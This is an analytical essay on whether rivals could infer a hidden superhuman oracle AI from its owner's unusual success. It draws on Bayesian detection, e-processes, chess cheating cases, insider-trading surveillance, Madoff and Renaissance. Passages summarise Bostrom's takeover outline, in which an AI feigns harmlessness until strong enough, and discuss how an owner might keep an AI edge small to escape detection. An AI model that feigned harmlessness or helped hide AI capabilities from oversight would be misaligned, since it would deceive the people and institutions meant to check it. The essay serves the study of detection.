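# Concealing a superhuman advisor from rivals who notice unusual success

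## What would be hidden, from whom, and why

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford, defined it this way in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). The owner types a question, the machine returns text, and any further change in the world comes from what people do with the answer. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts the oracle with the "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which pursues goals of its own.

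Both papers consider whether an oracle would be safe for the people around it. A machine far cleverer than its questioners might talk them into releasing it, or hide something harmful inside a useful design. But even if the oracle answers honestly and never tries to escape, its owner could use it selfishly or destructively, a risk Armstrong mentions in only half a sentence. He also argues that communists, libertarians, religious groups and neo-Nazis would disagree about which values to build into an AI that acts, but would all want the same safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Making an oracle safe in this sense therefore doesn't limit what its owner can use it for.

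Suppose one person, company or state secretly has such a system, and it is far better than any human expert. The system is the advisor, and whoever controls it is the owner. A rival is anyone who watches the owner's results and would respond if they learned of the advisor. Could rivals work out that the advisor exists just from the owner's unusual success in markets, laboratories, war or diplomacy? How much of that success would the owner have to give up to stop them?

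### Advice that pays leaves evidence

An advisor is useful only if its owner acts on its advice, for example by trading on a forecast, building a device it described, or moving troops to where it predicts an attack. Other people can see many of the outcomes, and rivals have some idea of how well the owner ought to do without hidden help, which is the baseline. The advisor is valuable to the extent that it raises the owner's results above this baseline, and a rival might notice that improvement.

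Some of the advisor's benefits are hard for rivals to detect, and any room the owner has for concealment comes from these. A firm that drops a bad merger on the advisor's warning gains a great deal, but competitors cannot see the loss it avoided. Other results are public but so noisy that a long run of good ones could be mistaken for luck.

The physicist Max Tegmark explored this problem in a story, *The Last Invention of Man*, published by the magazine Nautilus in 2017. A small team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus, keeps it off the internet, and comes to treat it as a perfect oracle. At first the team doubles its money every eight hours by having software do small paid tasks on an online marketplace, but it can't make more than about a million dollars a day there without attracting attention. It moves into animated films, with a cover story about independent producers in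 remote towns, and holds back films with lifelike simulated actors because they would reveal the AI. Within three months the films bring in over $100 million a day and outsiders are speculating that the company has a powerful AI. The team responds with a disinformation campaign and hires human screenwriters as a front. Tegmark decides what the public in his story believes, so the disguise's success there is not evidence that one would work in reality. The team's need to hold back is more instructive because it follows from the set-up, in which the team has more success to explain as the AI performs better.

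Rivals might also react to the success without learning its cause. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant worried about a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars for its masters. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets for good before it let a single actor dominate them like that. That prediction seems extreme, but it shows that hiding the AI would not be enough if rivals found the winnings themselves intolerable.

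### How long the secret would have to last

Bostrom calls the largest possible prize a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to dominate the world. An owner who reached that point could stop hiding the advisor, since no rival could do anything about it.

Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, compared an AI gaining power to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others objected that the conquests owed much of their success to disease and local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find local allies too, and might do its damage as "strategic advisor" to one side in a war between humans. That role is close to an oracle's, since an oracle can act only through other people.

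Paul Christiano was more sceptical in the same thread. He noted that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. He thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would seize the world's resources without serious repercussions. If he is right, the owner would have assets worth seizing long before it could defend them.

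Bostrom's four-phase outline of an AI takeover, summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, includes a similar period of concealment. Researchers first build an AI that can help to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. In the third phase, covert preparation, it works out a long-term plan and pretends to be harmless until it is strong enough not to need secrecy. In the last phase, overt implementation, it carries out the plan.

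In Bostrom's version, the AI hides from the people who built it, whereas here a human owner hides the AI from rivals. This makes the covert phase harder in one respect. Bostrom's AI could spend much of that phase thinking and looking docile, but an owner who needs the advisor's help to get money, technology or allies has to act on its advice while rivals are watching. The covert phase also has no natural end if the owner can't gain a decisive strategic advantage, as most surely can't.

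### Two kinds of evidence and three kinds of rival

A rival can learn about an advisor from its results or from physical evidence of the machine. The results include returns, discoveries, victories and a run of negotiations that went suspiciously well. The physical evidence includes chips, electricity use, buildings and staff.

A superhuman advisor leaves physical traces even if its owner never uses the advice, and the results of using it can give the owner away even if nobody ever finds the machine. A rival who discovers a large data centre learns that someone can run a great deal of AI, but very little about how good that AI is. A rival who sees extraordinary results learns that something is very good, but the cause could be talent, luck, a spy or an illegal tip. Hiding one kind of evidence does nothing to hide the other, and a rival who finds some of each can use the data centre to explain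 the results.

Opinion has shifted on whether the infrastructure could be hidden. One participant in the 2014 discussion thought that superintelligent AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no conspicuous infrastructure, only some computers and researchers whom a state could keep in a basement. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, shows a satellite image of the Stargate data-centre project in which an area the size of a football field is one small rectangle. The essay is the better guide for anyone who has to build the advisor from scratch, but the size of such projects matters less to a thief, because running a model takes far less computing power than developing one. The essay notes that a state which stole a sufficiently powerful system could quickly close the gap with its makers if it had enough computing power to run it.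 It adds that data centres which serve weak models to the public look very similar to those which run powerful models in private.

Observers also differ in what they can see and how they can respond. States have intelligence services and see the military and diplomatic record, and they can respond with theft, sabotage or a project of their own. Competitors see prices, products, patents and hiring, and know the trade well enough to judge what is normal. Regulators usually know less about the business, but they can demand records and order a company to stop. The owner's own government may take on each of these roles at different times, and may quickly go from protecting the owner to claiming the machine for itself.

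### Motives for secrecy

The essay is about a company in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass humans in every field of interest. Most of the company's motives for hiding its progress also apply to the owner of a finished advisor, who would be hiding the advice instead.

The first reason for a company to hide its system's capabilities is fear of theft. The more capable the system, the more an adversary state gains by stealing it, and the tight security needed to prevent theft tends to hide capabilities too. The second reason is competitors, who may double their efforts if they see the company pulling ahead, because they will expect the winner to take everything. The company may also fear its own government, which might order a slowdown or a shutdown if the public panicked about lost jobs or catastrophe,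 or might nationalise the project. The essay adds that a government could instead demand secrecy, since large military projects are secret by default.

The strength of these motives depends on the owner. A state has no reason to fear nationalisation but has strong reason to fear theft. A private trader with a stolen copy has all of these motives and must also avoid the police. The racing motive seems the weakest, because it assumes that competitors have unused resources they would spend on hearing the news. If they are already spending all they can raise, the news changes little.

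### Why companies have built in public, and what readers objected

The essay suggests three reasons why AI companies had mostly not chosen secrecy by 2025, despite its apparent appeal. Some founders (it names Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg) like to ship products and be seen doing it. A famous product makes hiring easier. Investors want to see users and revenue, which a secret product cannot have.

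The author expects the first two to weaken. Founders may change their minds under pressure, and a company whose AI systems do most of the research needs fewer recruits. Raising money is a harder problem. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, the middle of a range that runs from $70 million to $2 trillion, and compares this with privately funded projects such as the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in current money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. Private capital therefore exists on this scale, but the author admits to not having looked into the comparisons deeply, and they show only what investors will pay when they understand a project's purpose.

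One of the essay's proposals is that a secret project could avoid having to convince investors by offering limited access to firms in fields where intellectual labour earns an exceptional return, such as quantitative finance, or by competing in those fields directly. That might well raise the money, but it would also create a trading record, and the project would have to keep everyone else from inferring the advisor's abilities from it.

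The author concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. In the comments, one reader doubted that there would be much to hide, because progress would probably accelerate steadily, without a sudden jump, and cheap models a step or two behind the best would do much of the same work. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look like a jump from outside, if the company stopped releasing its best models. This answers the point about jumps but does less to answer the point about cheap models, which concerns how much the secret is worth. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a related doubt that the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised about Bostrom's book, that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power.

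If these critics are right, the advisor gives its owner only a small advantage, which is easier to pass off as skill and less worth hiding. Concealment becomes hard when the advisor really is far ahead.

The same reader also objected, more convincingly, that if only one or two firms could make the breakthrough, outsiders would know whom to watch. A rival with two suspects needs much less evidence than one with thousands, and the most likely owners of such an advisor are the companies and states already under suspicion.

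### The inventor who wants to be believed

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016) considers the reverse problem in a chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* called "How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence So No One Else Can Steal It". The inventor has built the system but is afraid to say so, because security agencies, armies, corporations, foreign governments and competing scientists would all try to steal it. Some might also restrict the inventor's freedom, either to prevent leaks or to make sure of help in understanding the machine. The inventor therefore wants to prove possession without handing anything over. For this, Yampolskiy turns to zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic procedures by which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth.

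A looser version of the idea needs no cryptography. A sceptic chooses problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check, and the inventor sends back the answers. After enough correct answers, the sceptic has to believe that the machine can solve such problems, but still has no idea how it works.

An owner who wants to stay hidden risks running this test by accident, because each checkable feat that nobody else could manage is evidence. It is weaker evidence than the inventor's. The sceptic picks the problems and sees every answer, while a rival sees only the results that become public, does not know what the owner was attempting, and may never hear of the failures.

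### What exists now

Systems in October 2026 match parts of this description. The strongest outperform most specialists in some areas of mathematics and programming, and many people already use them as advisors. Nobody has publicly shown a system that reliably beats the best human experts on every kind of question a government or investment firm would ask. The public evidence is weakest for questions about what other people will do next.

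No one has uncovered a hidden superhuman general advisor, which could mean either that none has existed or that one has been hidden well. The evidence on whether such a secret could last therefore comes from analogies with chess players who take moves from an engine, governments that read enemy codes, traders with private information, and countries that briefly had a technology no other country had. Historians can study a concealment only after someone has exposed it or confessed to it, so these cases underrepresent secrets that lasted.

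## How hidden help can be inferred from a record of success

A rival who sees anomalous success, meaning a record that would be improbable under the baseline, has at least two possible explanations, which are that the owner achieved it unaided or had hidden help. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for weighing them. Alan Turing set out this rule for codebreakers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War paper that stayed secret for decades.

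The rival starts with prior odds, the odds they would have given for hidden help before seeing any results. They then work out how probable the results are with hidden help and how probable they are without it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which Turing calls the "factor", and this converts the prior odds into posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

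Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. Turing supposes that one man in five does, though he admits that his figures are probably wrong, so the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4. This man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Two thirds of heart-failure victims die in bed but only a quarter of other men do, so the first fact multiplies the odds by 8/3. The other two multiply them by 12/5 and by 10. Together the three facts multiply the odds by 64, which makes them 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

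The factors multiply because the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. This holds under either explanation, so the ratio of the two products equals the product of the ratios. Turing often had many factors to combine, sometimes thousands, and found it easier to add their logarithms.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual results gives a badly wrong answer if the results aren't independent. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, recall the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million, a figure that treated the deaths as independent. Similarly, if a fund profits from a hundred trades based on one opinion about interest rates, it has been right only once. When results are related, a rival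 has to multiply the probability of each result given the ones before it.

### How many results it takes

Suppose the owner makes a series of public yes-or-no calls, and anyone without help would be right half the time. The rival wants to know whether the owner has an advisor that is right 60% of the time. A correct call has probability 0.6 with the advisor and 0.5 without it, so it multiplies the odds by 1.2. A wrong call multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the advisor exists, the average log evidence per call, in natural logarithms, is

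c = 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.020

The rival also picks α, the rate of false alarms they will tolerate, and waits for the likelihood ratio to reach 1/α. The detection time is roughly

n = log(1/α) / c

With α at 1%, the rival waits until the evidence favours a hidden advisor by 100 to 1. The last column of the table is for a more sceptical rival, who initially thinks that one actor in 10,000 has such an advisor and wants posterior odds of 100 to 1.

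| Hit rate with the advisor | Log evidence per call (c) | Calls for evidence of 100 to 1 | Calls for posterior odds of 100 to 1, from a prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 920 | 2,760 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 229 | 690 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 56 | 168 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 13 | 38 |

A sceptic who needs evidence of a million to one takes only three times as long to detect the help as someone who needs 100 to 1, because the logarithm of a million is three times the logarithm of a hundred.

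The size of the advantage matters more. Cutting the hit rate from 60% to 55% halves the owner's edge over chance and quadruples the detection time. By the time the evidence reaches 100 to 1, an owner at 55% has made about 46 more correct calls than chance would give, while an owner at 90% has made only about five more. A patient owner can therefore gain more before being detected by keeping the edge small, but the extra success an owner can hide in a given number of calls grows only with the square root of that number.

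Individual records vary widely around these averages. An owner with a 60% advisor typically gets about 137 of 229 calls right, but 130 or 144 would not be unusual. The evidence for an advisor is only 5 to 1 at 130 correct calls, but more than 1,400 to 1 at 144.

### Watching with no fixed end

A real rival will check the record after every result, rather than waiting to collect 229, and raise the alarm when it seems suspicious enough. With ordinary significance tests this is a serious mistake, because anyone who keeps testing an honest record at the 5% level will eventually find a "significant" result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

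The rival can also measure the evidence as a gambler's winnings. They start with an imaginary pound and bet it against the baseline, reinvesting everything after each result. If the baseline is a 50% success rate and the advisor would raise it to 60%, the pound becomes £1.20 after a hit and 80p after a miss. If the baseline is right, these gains and losses average out, so the gambler can't expect to make money. If the owner has the advisor, the fortune tends to grow exponentially. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the best possible bet pays out the likelihood ratio, so the fortune shows how strongly the record favours the advisor over the baseline.

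A running total of this kind is an e-process. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the baseline, whenever the rival chooses to stop. By Ville's inequality, if the baseline is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents this as an extension of Markov's inequality, the rule that a non-negative quantity averaging 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. A rival who waits for the total to reach 100 before making an accusation therefore has at most a 1% chance of accusing a particular honest owner, even after decades of watching. The threshold can be stricter than necessary, and *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a rival who commits to a final date can use a lower one.

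Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, tested the method on simulated chess matches, scoring each game by how unusual the play looked. In one match with heavy computer help, the running total rose to 45 after four games, fell below 10 over the next five, and passed 100 at the tenth. Two surprising games supplied almost all the evidence. Over 400 such matches, the median detection time was 14 games; the formula had predicted 14.7. None of the 400 honest matches triggered a detection.

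The formula was less accurate when the help was moderate. It predicted that crossing the threshold would take 158 games, but 46% of those matches crossed it within 60, because luck matters more when each game adds little evidence. Turk and Polson also generated the honest games themselves and so knew the baseline, which a real rival has to estimate.

The rival also has to guess how good the advisor is. Someone who tests for a 60% hit rate when the true rate is 55% will gather practically no evidence however long they watch, because the gains from hits and the losses from misses almost exactly cancel. The rival can instead split the initial stake among several possible hit rates. Splitting it equally among ten reduces the final winnings by at most a factor of ten, since the tenth placed on the right rate still grows at full speed. At a 60% hit rate, this adds about 114 calls to the detection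 time.

### The accusation against Hikaru Nakamura

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, insinuated on his blog that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated online. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points from 46 games of blitz, with three minutes per player per game, and Kramnik thought the run too improbable. Nobody has produced evidence that Nakamura cheated. According to Turk and Polson, the fair-play team at Chess.com, which hosted the games, had generated nearly 2,000 reports on him and found nothing.

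Maharaj and colleagues replied that Kramnik had committed the prosecutor's fallacy by confusing the probability of the streak if Nakamura was honest with the probability that Nakamura was honest given the streak. To work out the second, they first converted the players' ratings, 3300 for Nakamura and an average of 2933 for his opponents, into an 89% chance that Nakamura would win each game. The probability of his winning exactly 45 of 46 games is then 0.0286, or about 1 in 35.

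They took their prior from a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that online cheating "must be 1 in 10,000". They also assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce the streak, which is the assumption least favourable to Nakamura. The streak is then 35 times as likely if he cheated as if he didn't. Combined with the prior, this gives odds of 286 to 1 in favour of innocence, a probability of 99.65%. With a prior of 1 in 500, the probability of innocence falls to 93.5%.

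Both inputs are less certain than their decimal places imply. Maharaj and colleagues take Anand to mean one *player* in 10,000, while *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?*, an account of their work from Polson's business school, Chicago Booth, takes him to mean one *game* in 10,000. The baseline is also open to dispute. Chess.com's chief executive asked Rosenthal for an independent analysis. In *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2025), Rosenthal fitted the chances of wins and draws to 293,047 Chess.com games and put the probability of the same streak at 1 in 521.

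Much of the gap comes from draws. The rating formula gives an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, but Maharaj and colleagues used that score as the chance of winning outright. If Rosenthal's figure replaces theirs, the odds of innocence drop from 286 to 1 to about 19 to 1, and with a prior of 1 in 500 the odds are roughly even. Two careful analyses of the same 46 games can therefore support quite different levels of suspicion, even before considering why Kramnik was looking at those games.

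### Many chances to look suspicious

Nakamura argued in his defence that Kramnik had cherry-picked the streak from thousands of games. Maharaj and colleagues reject this defence too, citing the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence lies in the observed data, so the rule for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant.

Rosenthal treats the choice of games as central. Twelve heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 4,096, but such a run appeared in 69.8% of his simulations of 10,000 coin flips. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site in just over ten years. Rosenthal simulated all of these games 10,000 times, using only the players' ratings and who had the white pieces. In 45% of the simulations, the least likely streak was at least as improbable as Nakamura's actual least likely one, a 41-game run with a probability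 of 1 in 6,943. The streak that started the dispute was only his eleventh least likely.

Rosenthal's argument is stronger. The likelihood principle applies to all the data, including the other 57,375 games, so anyone who claims that Nakamura cheats habitually has to explain those too. The claim that he cheated only in these 46 games needs a much smaller prior, because his career contains more than 1,200 separate stretches of that length.

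A rival watching many actors at once has the same difficulty. Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false alarm for each honest owner separately, so a government that monitors 10,000 honest firms at the 1% level could expect up to 100 false alarms. Turk and Polson suggest averaging the gamblers' fortunes across everyone under observation, since the average still obeys the 1% limit even if the results are related. One firm would need evidence of a million to one to raise the average across 10,000 firms to 100 by itself, which is the same evidence needed with a prior of 1 in 10,000. With only two suspects, 200 to 1 would be enough.

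Survivorship bias can mislead even a rival who isn't searching for unusual records. If 10,000 people guess coin flips, about ten will get the first ten right, and those are the people the rival will hear about. Hiding failures has a similar effect. If a forecaster with no help makes 300 calls, gets half of them right and drops 50 of the mistakes from the record, it will show 150 hits out of 250. Taken at face value, that record favors an advisor who is right 60% of the time over unaided guessing by about 150 to 1.

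### When the baseline is wrong

The worked example assumed that an unaided owner is right half the time. If the owner's staff are skilled enough to be right 60% of the time without a machine, a rival using the same test will wrongly infer hidden help, and a longer record will only make the rival more confident in the mistake.

A cautious rival can allow for skill by treating any hit rate up to 55% as innocent and making only bets that no innocent owner would be expected to lose. Detecting an advisor that is right 60% of the time then takes about 900 calls instead of 229. This test will probably never detect an owner who uses the advisor just enough to reach 55%.

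An owner's past record may not show what is normal for them. Rosenthal points out that a player who cheated steadily in every game would earn a high rating, which would make later winning streaks look unremarkable. Kramnik similarly objected that Nakamura's own games should not be used to set the baseline for judging him. Rosenthal refitted the model to 92,872 games without Nakamura, and Nakamura's streaks became slightly less surprising. However, the refitted model still uses Nakamura's rating, which depends on his results.

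An owner who has had an advisor throughout a public career would be protected in the same way as someone who cheats consistently, because rivals would have no unaided results for comparison. If the owner acquires the advisor midway, rivals can compare results from before and after. Even then, a sudden improvement can come from motivation and preparation, as Rosenthal notes of chess players.

### Something hidden, but what?

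Ruling out luck is easier than identifying the secret. In another of Turing's examples, three intercepted messages have the same two letters in the same two places. He guesses a prior of 1 in 5 million that the cipher has a rule fixing those letters, but the coincidence would be so unlikely without one that the odds rise to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He calls this argument partly fallacious because it considers only a permanent rule or pure chance. The letters might instead be fixed for that day only, or stand for a common pair such as TH. Turing writes that it is always necessary to allow for "other theories not yet suggested".

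Success that looks like the result of hidden help often has an ordinary cause. *The Problem of Catching Chess Cheaters* (2014) reports that when the computer scientist Kenneth Regan checked players' public suspicions of computer help, most had innocent explanations, such as strong moves that were forced or mistakes by the accuser.

If a rival rules out the dull explanations for a record of success, several secret ones may fit it equally well. Suppose the rival starts by giving an AI advisor a probability of 1 in 10,000 and ordinary inside information a probability of 1 in 100, and either would produce a 60% hit rate. After enough calls, the evidence favors a hidden source over luck by a million to one, and the rival can be nearly certain that the owner has one. But inside information is still a hundred times as likely as the advisor, and more calls of the same kind won't change that. German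 investigators faced a similar choice in the Second World War, and attributed suspicious losses to spies and radar while the Allies were reading Enigma.

A rival may be able to do damage without knowing the exact secret. *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* (Rosenthal, 2014) describes how simple statistics helped show that lottery ticket sellers in Ontario had been winning too many major prizes. The total couldn't show which sellers were guilty, but the scandal led to criminal charges, jail time, the dismissal of two chief executives and payouts of more than $20 million.

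The rival needs results that a leak would not explain to tell an advisor from a leak. A spy in a finance ministry could explain a good run in the bond market but not a new alloy. Suppose that success in each additional, unrelated field is ten times more probable with an advisor than with inside information. In the earlier example, the odds were a hundred to one in favor of inside information. Success in two such fields would make the two explanations equally likely, and success in a third would make an advisor ten times as likely as inside information.

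## Financial markets: surveillance of informed trading and implausible returns

An owner who wanted to profit from good forecasts would probably start with financial markets, where trading on a forecast doesn't require a factory or an army. Regulators and exchanges already monitor these markets for trades that seem suspiciously well informed, and they keep a record of every trade, which the owner can't edit. They usually look for insiders, who trade on confidential information they have a duty to protect.

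### From a suspicious trade to a suspect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, runs one of the largest searches for insider trading. Its *Insider Trading Detection* (2024) describes a programme that monitors all trading in stocks, options and bonds around important news, and sends hundreds of referrals a year to law enforcement and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator.

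After a company announces a merger, FINRA looks for accounts that traded before the announcement and tries to connect their holders with people who knew it was coming. In FindKnowDo's *FINRA VP Describes "Insider Trading Detection Program*, Karen Braine, who runs the programme, says her team starts with millions of trades, picks out the most suspicious accounts, and then investigates the people behind them, using social media and checks on who lives or works near whom. A typical investigation takes six to eight months and produces a document of 10 to 30 pages.

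The SEC can also start an investigation with the trader. Its Analysis and Detection Center, founded in 2010, searches 15 years of data for people who repeatedly made well-timed trades before corporate news, according to the Taipei Times (2016). One of its tools, ARTEMIS, follows traders over time and across many companies' securities, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar said in a speech reported by New England Biz Law Update (2018). By 2016 the center's approach had produced nine cases, about 7% of the cases the SEC had filed since 2014 over trading on confidential corporate information.

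Comparing trades across companies can expose a trader whose disguise would work for any single trade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019) describes how a man named Yan traded on information from his wife. He had studied earlier SEC cases and used a brokerage account in another name. The SEC noticed that the account's profitable trades involved deals advised by the same law firm, and traced them to him.

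A trader who profits on hundreds of companies may still be using leaked information. FINRA describes a ring that made over $82 million by trading ahead of more than 500 earnings announcements, which hackers had stolen. Its record could have been mistaken for a remarkable talent for reading company accounts.

An inquiry can also produce evidence because people hear about it. FINRA cites the case of Tyler Loudon, who bought shares in TravelCenters before the oil company BP agreed to buy it. By the SEC's account, Loudon learned that FINRA was asking about the deal and confessed to his wife, a BP manager who had worked on it, and she told her employer. If an owner's staff know about the advisor, news of an inquiry could likewise lead one of them to reveal it.

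### What a column of monthly returns can reveal

Investors and competitors rarely see a fund's trades, but they may see its monthly returns. Researchers have developed tests for whether such returns are believable.

One test looks for returns that are too smooth. *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (Getmansky, Lo and Makarov, 2004) models a reported return as a weighted average of recent true returns. Suppose a fund reports half of this month's true return plus half of last month's. Its average return stays the same, but its volatility falls by 29%, so it looks safer than it is. The averaging can be detected because each true return now appears in two consecutive reports. If the true returns are unrelated from month to month, consecutive reported returns have a correlation of 0.5. Dishonest managers can produce this pattern, but so can honest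 ones whose assets seldom trade and therefore have out-of-date prices.

Another test counts small losses, because a manager who has lost 0.1% in a month may be tempted to report a tiny gain. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses, with a sharp break at zero. The break disappeared in the three months before an audit, which is hard to explain if the managers were just good at avoiding losses.

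A fund with a real advisor would probably pass both tests, so its returns would look extraordinary but not faked. If its monthly returns averaged 2% with a volatility of 1%, it would have few losses, but lower returns would become steadily rarer, with no sudden drop at zero. Because its forecasts would be new each month, there would also be little reason for one month's return to resemble the last.

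A stronger test is to check whether the stated strategy could have produced the returns. It worked against Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange. He ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying clients' withdrawals with other clients' deposits.

### Madoff: the right answer, eight years early

Madoff said he bought shares in large American companies and limited the risk with options on the S&P 100 index. He would buy puts, which would pay him if the index fell below a certain level, and sell calls, which would give up any gains above a higher level. Between those two levels, his clients would gain or lose roughly what the market did.

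Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing firm in Boston, tried to reproduce Madoff's results and couldn't. He first wrote to the SEC in May 2000. In a longer submission in 2005, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, he noted that Madoff had reported only seven losing months out of 174. The market falls in roughly a third of months. If Madoff's strategy lost money whenever the market fell, and months were independent, the chance of seven or fewer losing months would be less than one in a hundred billion billion.

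In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) used historical prices to reconstruct Madoff's stated strategy and work out the best ratio of return to risk that it could be expected to deliver. The fund through which many clients invested with Madoff had reported gains of around 10% a year with a volatility of about 2.5%, a ratio far above that limit.

These calculations assume that the manager can't foresee which months will be bad. Madoff claimed some ability to time the market, and an owner with a superhuman advisor might actually have that ability and move into cash before each fall. Nobody could therefore tell a fraud from a perfect forecaster by the returns alone. Markopolos had a better argument: too few S&P 100 options existed to protect the sums Madoff was managing, and foresight couldn't have made up for the shortage.

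Markopolos told the SEC that Madoff was highly likely to be running a Ponzi scheme. He also raised front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just ahead of his customers' orders, but thought it unlikely. The SEC's inspector general later counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, followed by three examinations and two investigations. Staff didn't verify his trades with an independent party in any of them. Several of these inquiries focused on front-running, which would have required the trades to be real. Madoff's standing in the industry helped him, and some staff distrusted Markopolos because he was a competitor. The fraud ended in December 2008, when clients asked for about $7 billion and Madoff couldn't pay.

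This delay is only partly reassuring for the owner of a hidden advisor. It shows that authorities may ignore a correct inference for years, especially if it sounds outlandish and the suspect is respected. But one request to the clearing house that supposedly held the shares would have exposed Madoff. An owner whose trades were real would pass that check, because the SEC would confirm the profits without learning where they came from.

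### Medallion: extraordinary returns with a secret method

Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons, has been in roughly that position. Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, calculated that $100 invested in the firm's Medallion fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, before fees and with all profits reinvested. That is a compound return of 63.3% a year, and the fund had no losing year in that period. Its returns also tended to move slightly against the market, so Cornell could not explain them as a reward for taking ordinary market risk.

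Rivals knew about the fund's success for decades and could reasonably infer that it wasn't luck. They knew from its hiring of mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists that its method was statistical. But they couldn't work out which patterns it traded on, and they would have learned very little from individual trades. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), quotes its co-chief executive Robert Mercer as saying that it was right 50.75% of the time. By the detection-time formula given earlier, an observer would need about 41,000 trades with that success rate before the evidence against pure chance reached 100 to 1.

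The same tiny edge becomes obvious over many trades. If a fund makes 100,000 equal, independent bets at even odds and has a 50.75% chance of winning each one, its chance of not making a profit is about one in a million. An advisor that gave its owner thousands of slightly better than even forecasts would therefore be easy to detect from the annual accounts, even though it would be very hard to detect from any single trade.

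Medallion could use its edge on only a limited amount of money. A large order pushes the price against the buyer, and a pattern that earns millions may vanish when a fund tries to earn billions from it. Renaissance kept Medallion at around $10 billion, paid out the profits and eventually removed outside investors. If $10 billion had instead compounded at 63.3% a year for ten years, it would have become about $1.3 trillion. Medallion's owners became very rich, but they never came close to a level of dominance that would have forced governments to respond.

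Renaissance sued a competitor, Millennium, after two Renaissance researchers moved there in 2003, and a US Senate committee investigated the tax arrangements of Renaissance's Medallion fund in 2014. Neither dispute made the fund's method public. Medallion's success also had a believable explanation, since people already expect a firm full of gifted mathematicians to trade well. A similar firm that acquired a superhuman advisor today could offer the same explanation.

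### Jane Street in India

Another trading firm, Jane Street, exposed part of its secret through a lawsuit meant to protect it. In April 2024 it sued Millennium and two of its own former traders in New York, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy. The lawyers tried to keep the details confidential, but it emerged in court that the strategy involved Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. The parties settled that December.

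Competitors learned from the disclosure where to look, and it drew the attention of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator. In July 2025 SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets and ordered it to give up ₹4,843 crore, then about $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, SEBI alleged that the firm bought shares and futures to support an index of bank stocks while building much larger options positions that would profit when the index fell. Jane Street denies manipulation. SEBI lifted the ban after the firm deposited the money in escrow.

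Two earlier reviews reportedly found no evidence that Jane Street moved the index to benefit its options positions. The National Stock Exchange completed one in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department completed the other a month later. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that they covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's later order. Jane Street's lawyer said that SEBI opened a new investigation after a UAE-based hedge fund complained and met one of the regulator's senior members. If that is right, a rival that couldn't copy the strategy prompted an investigation by a regulator with the power to stop it.

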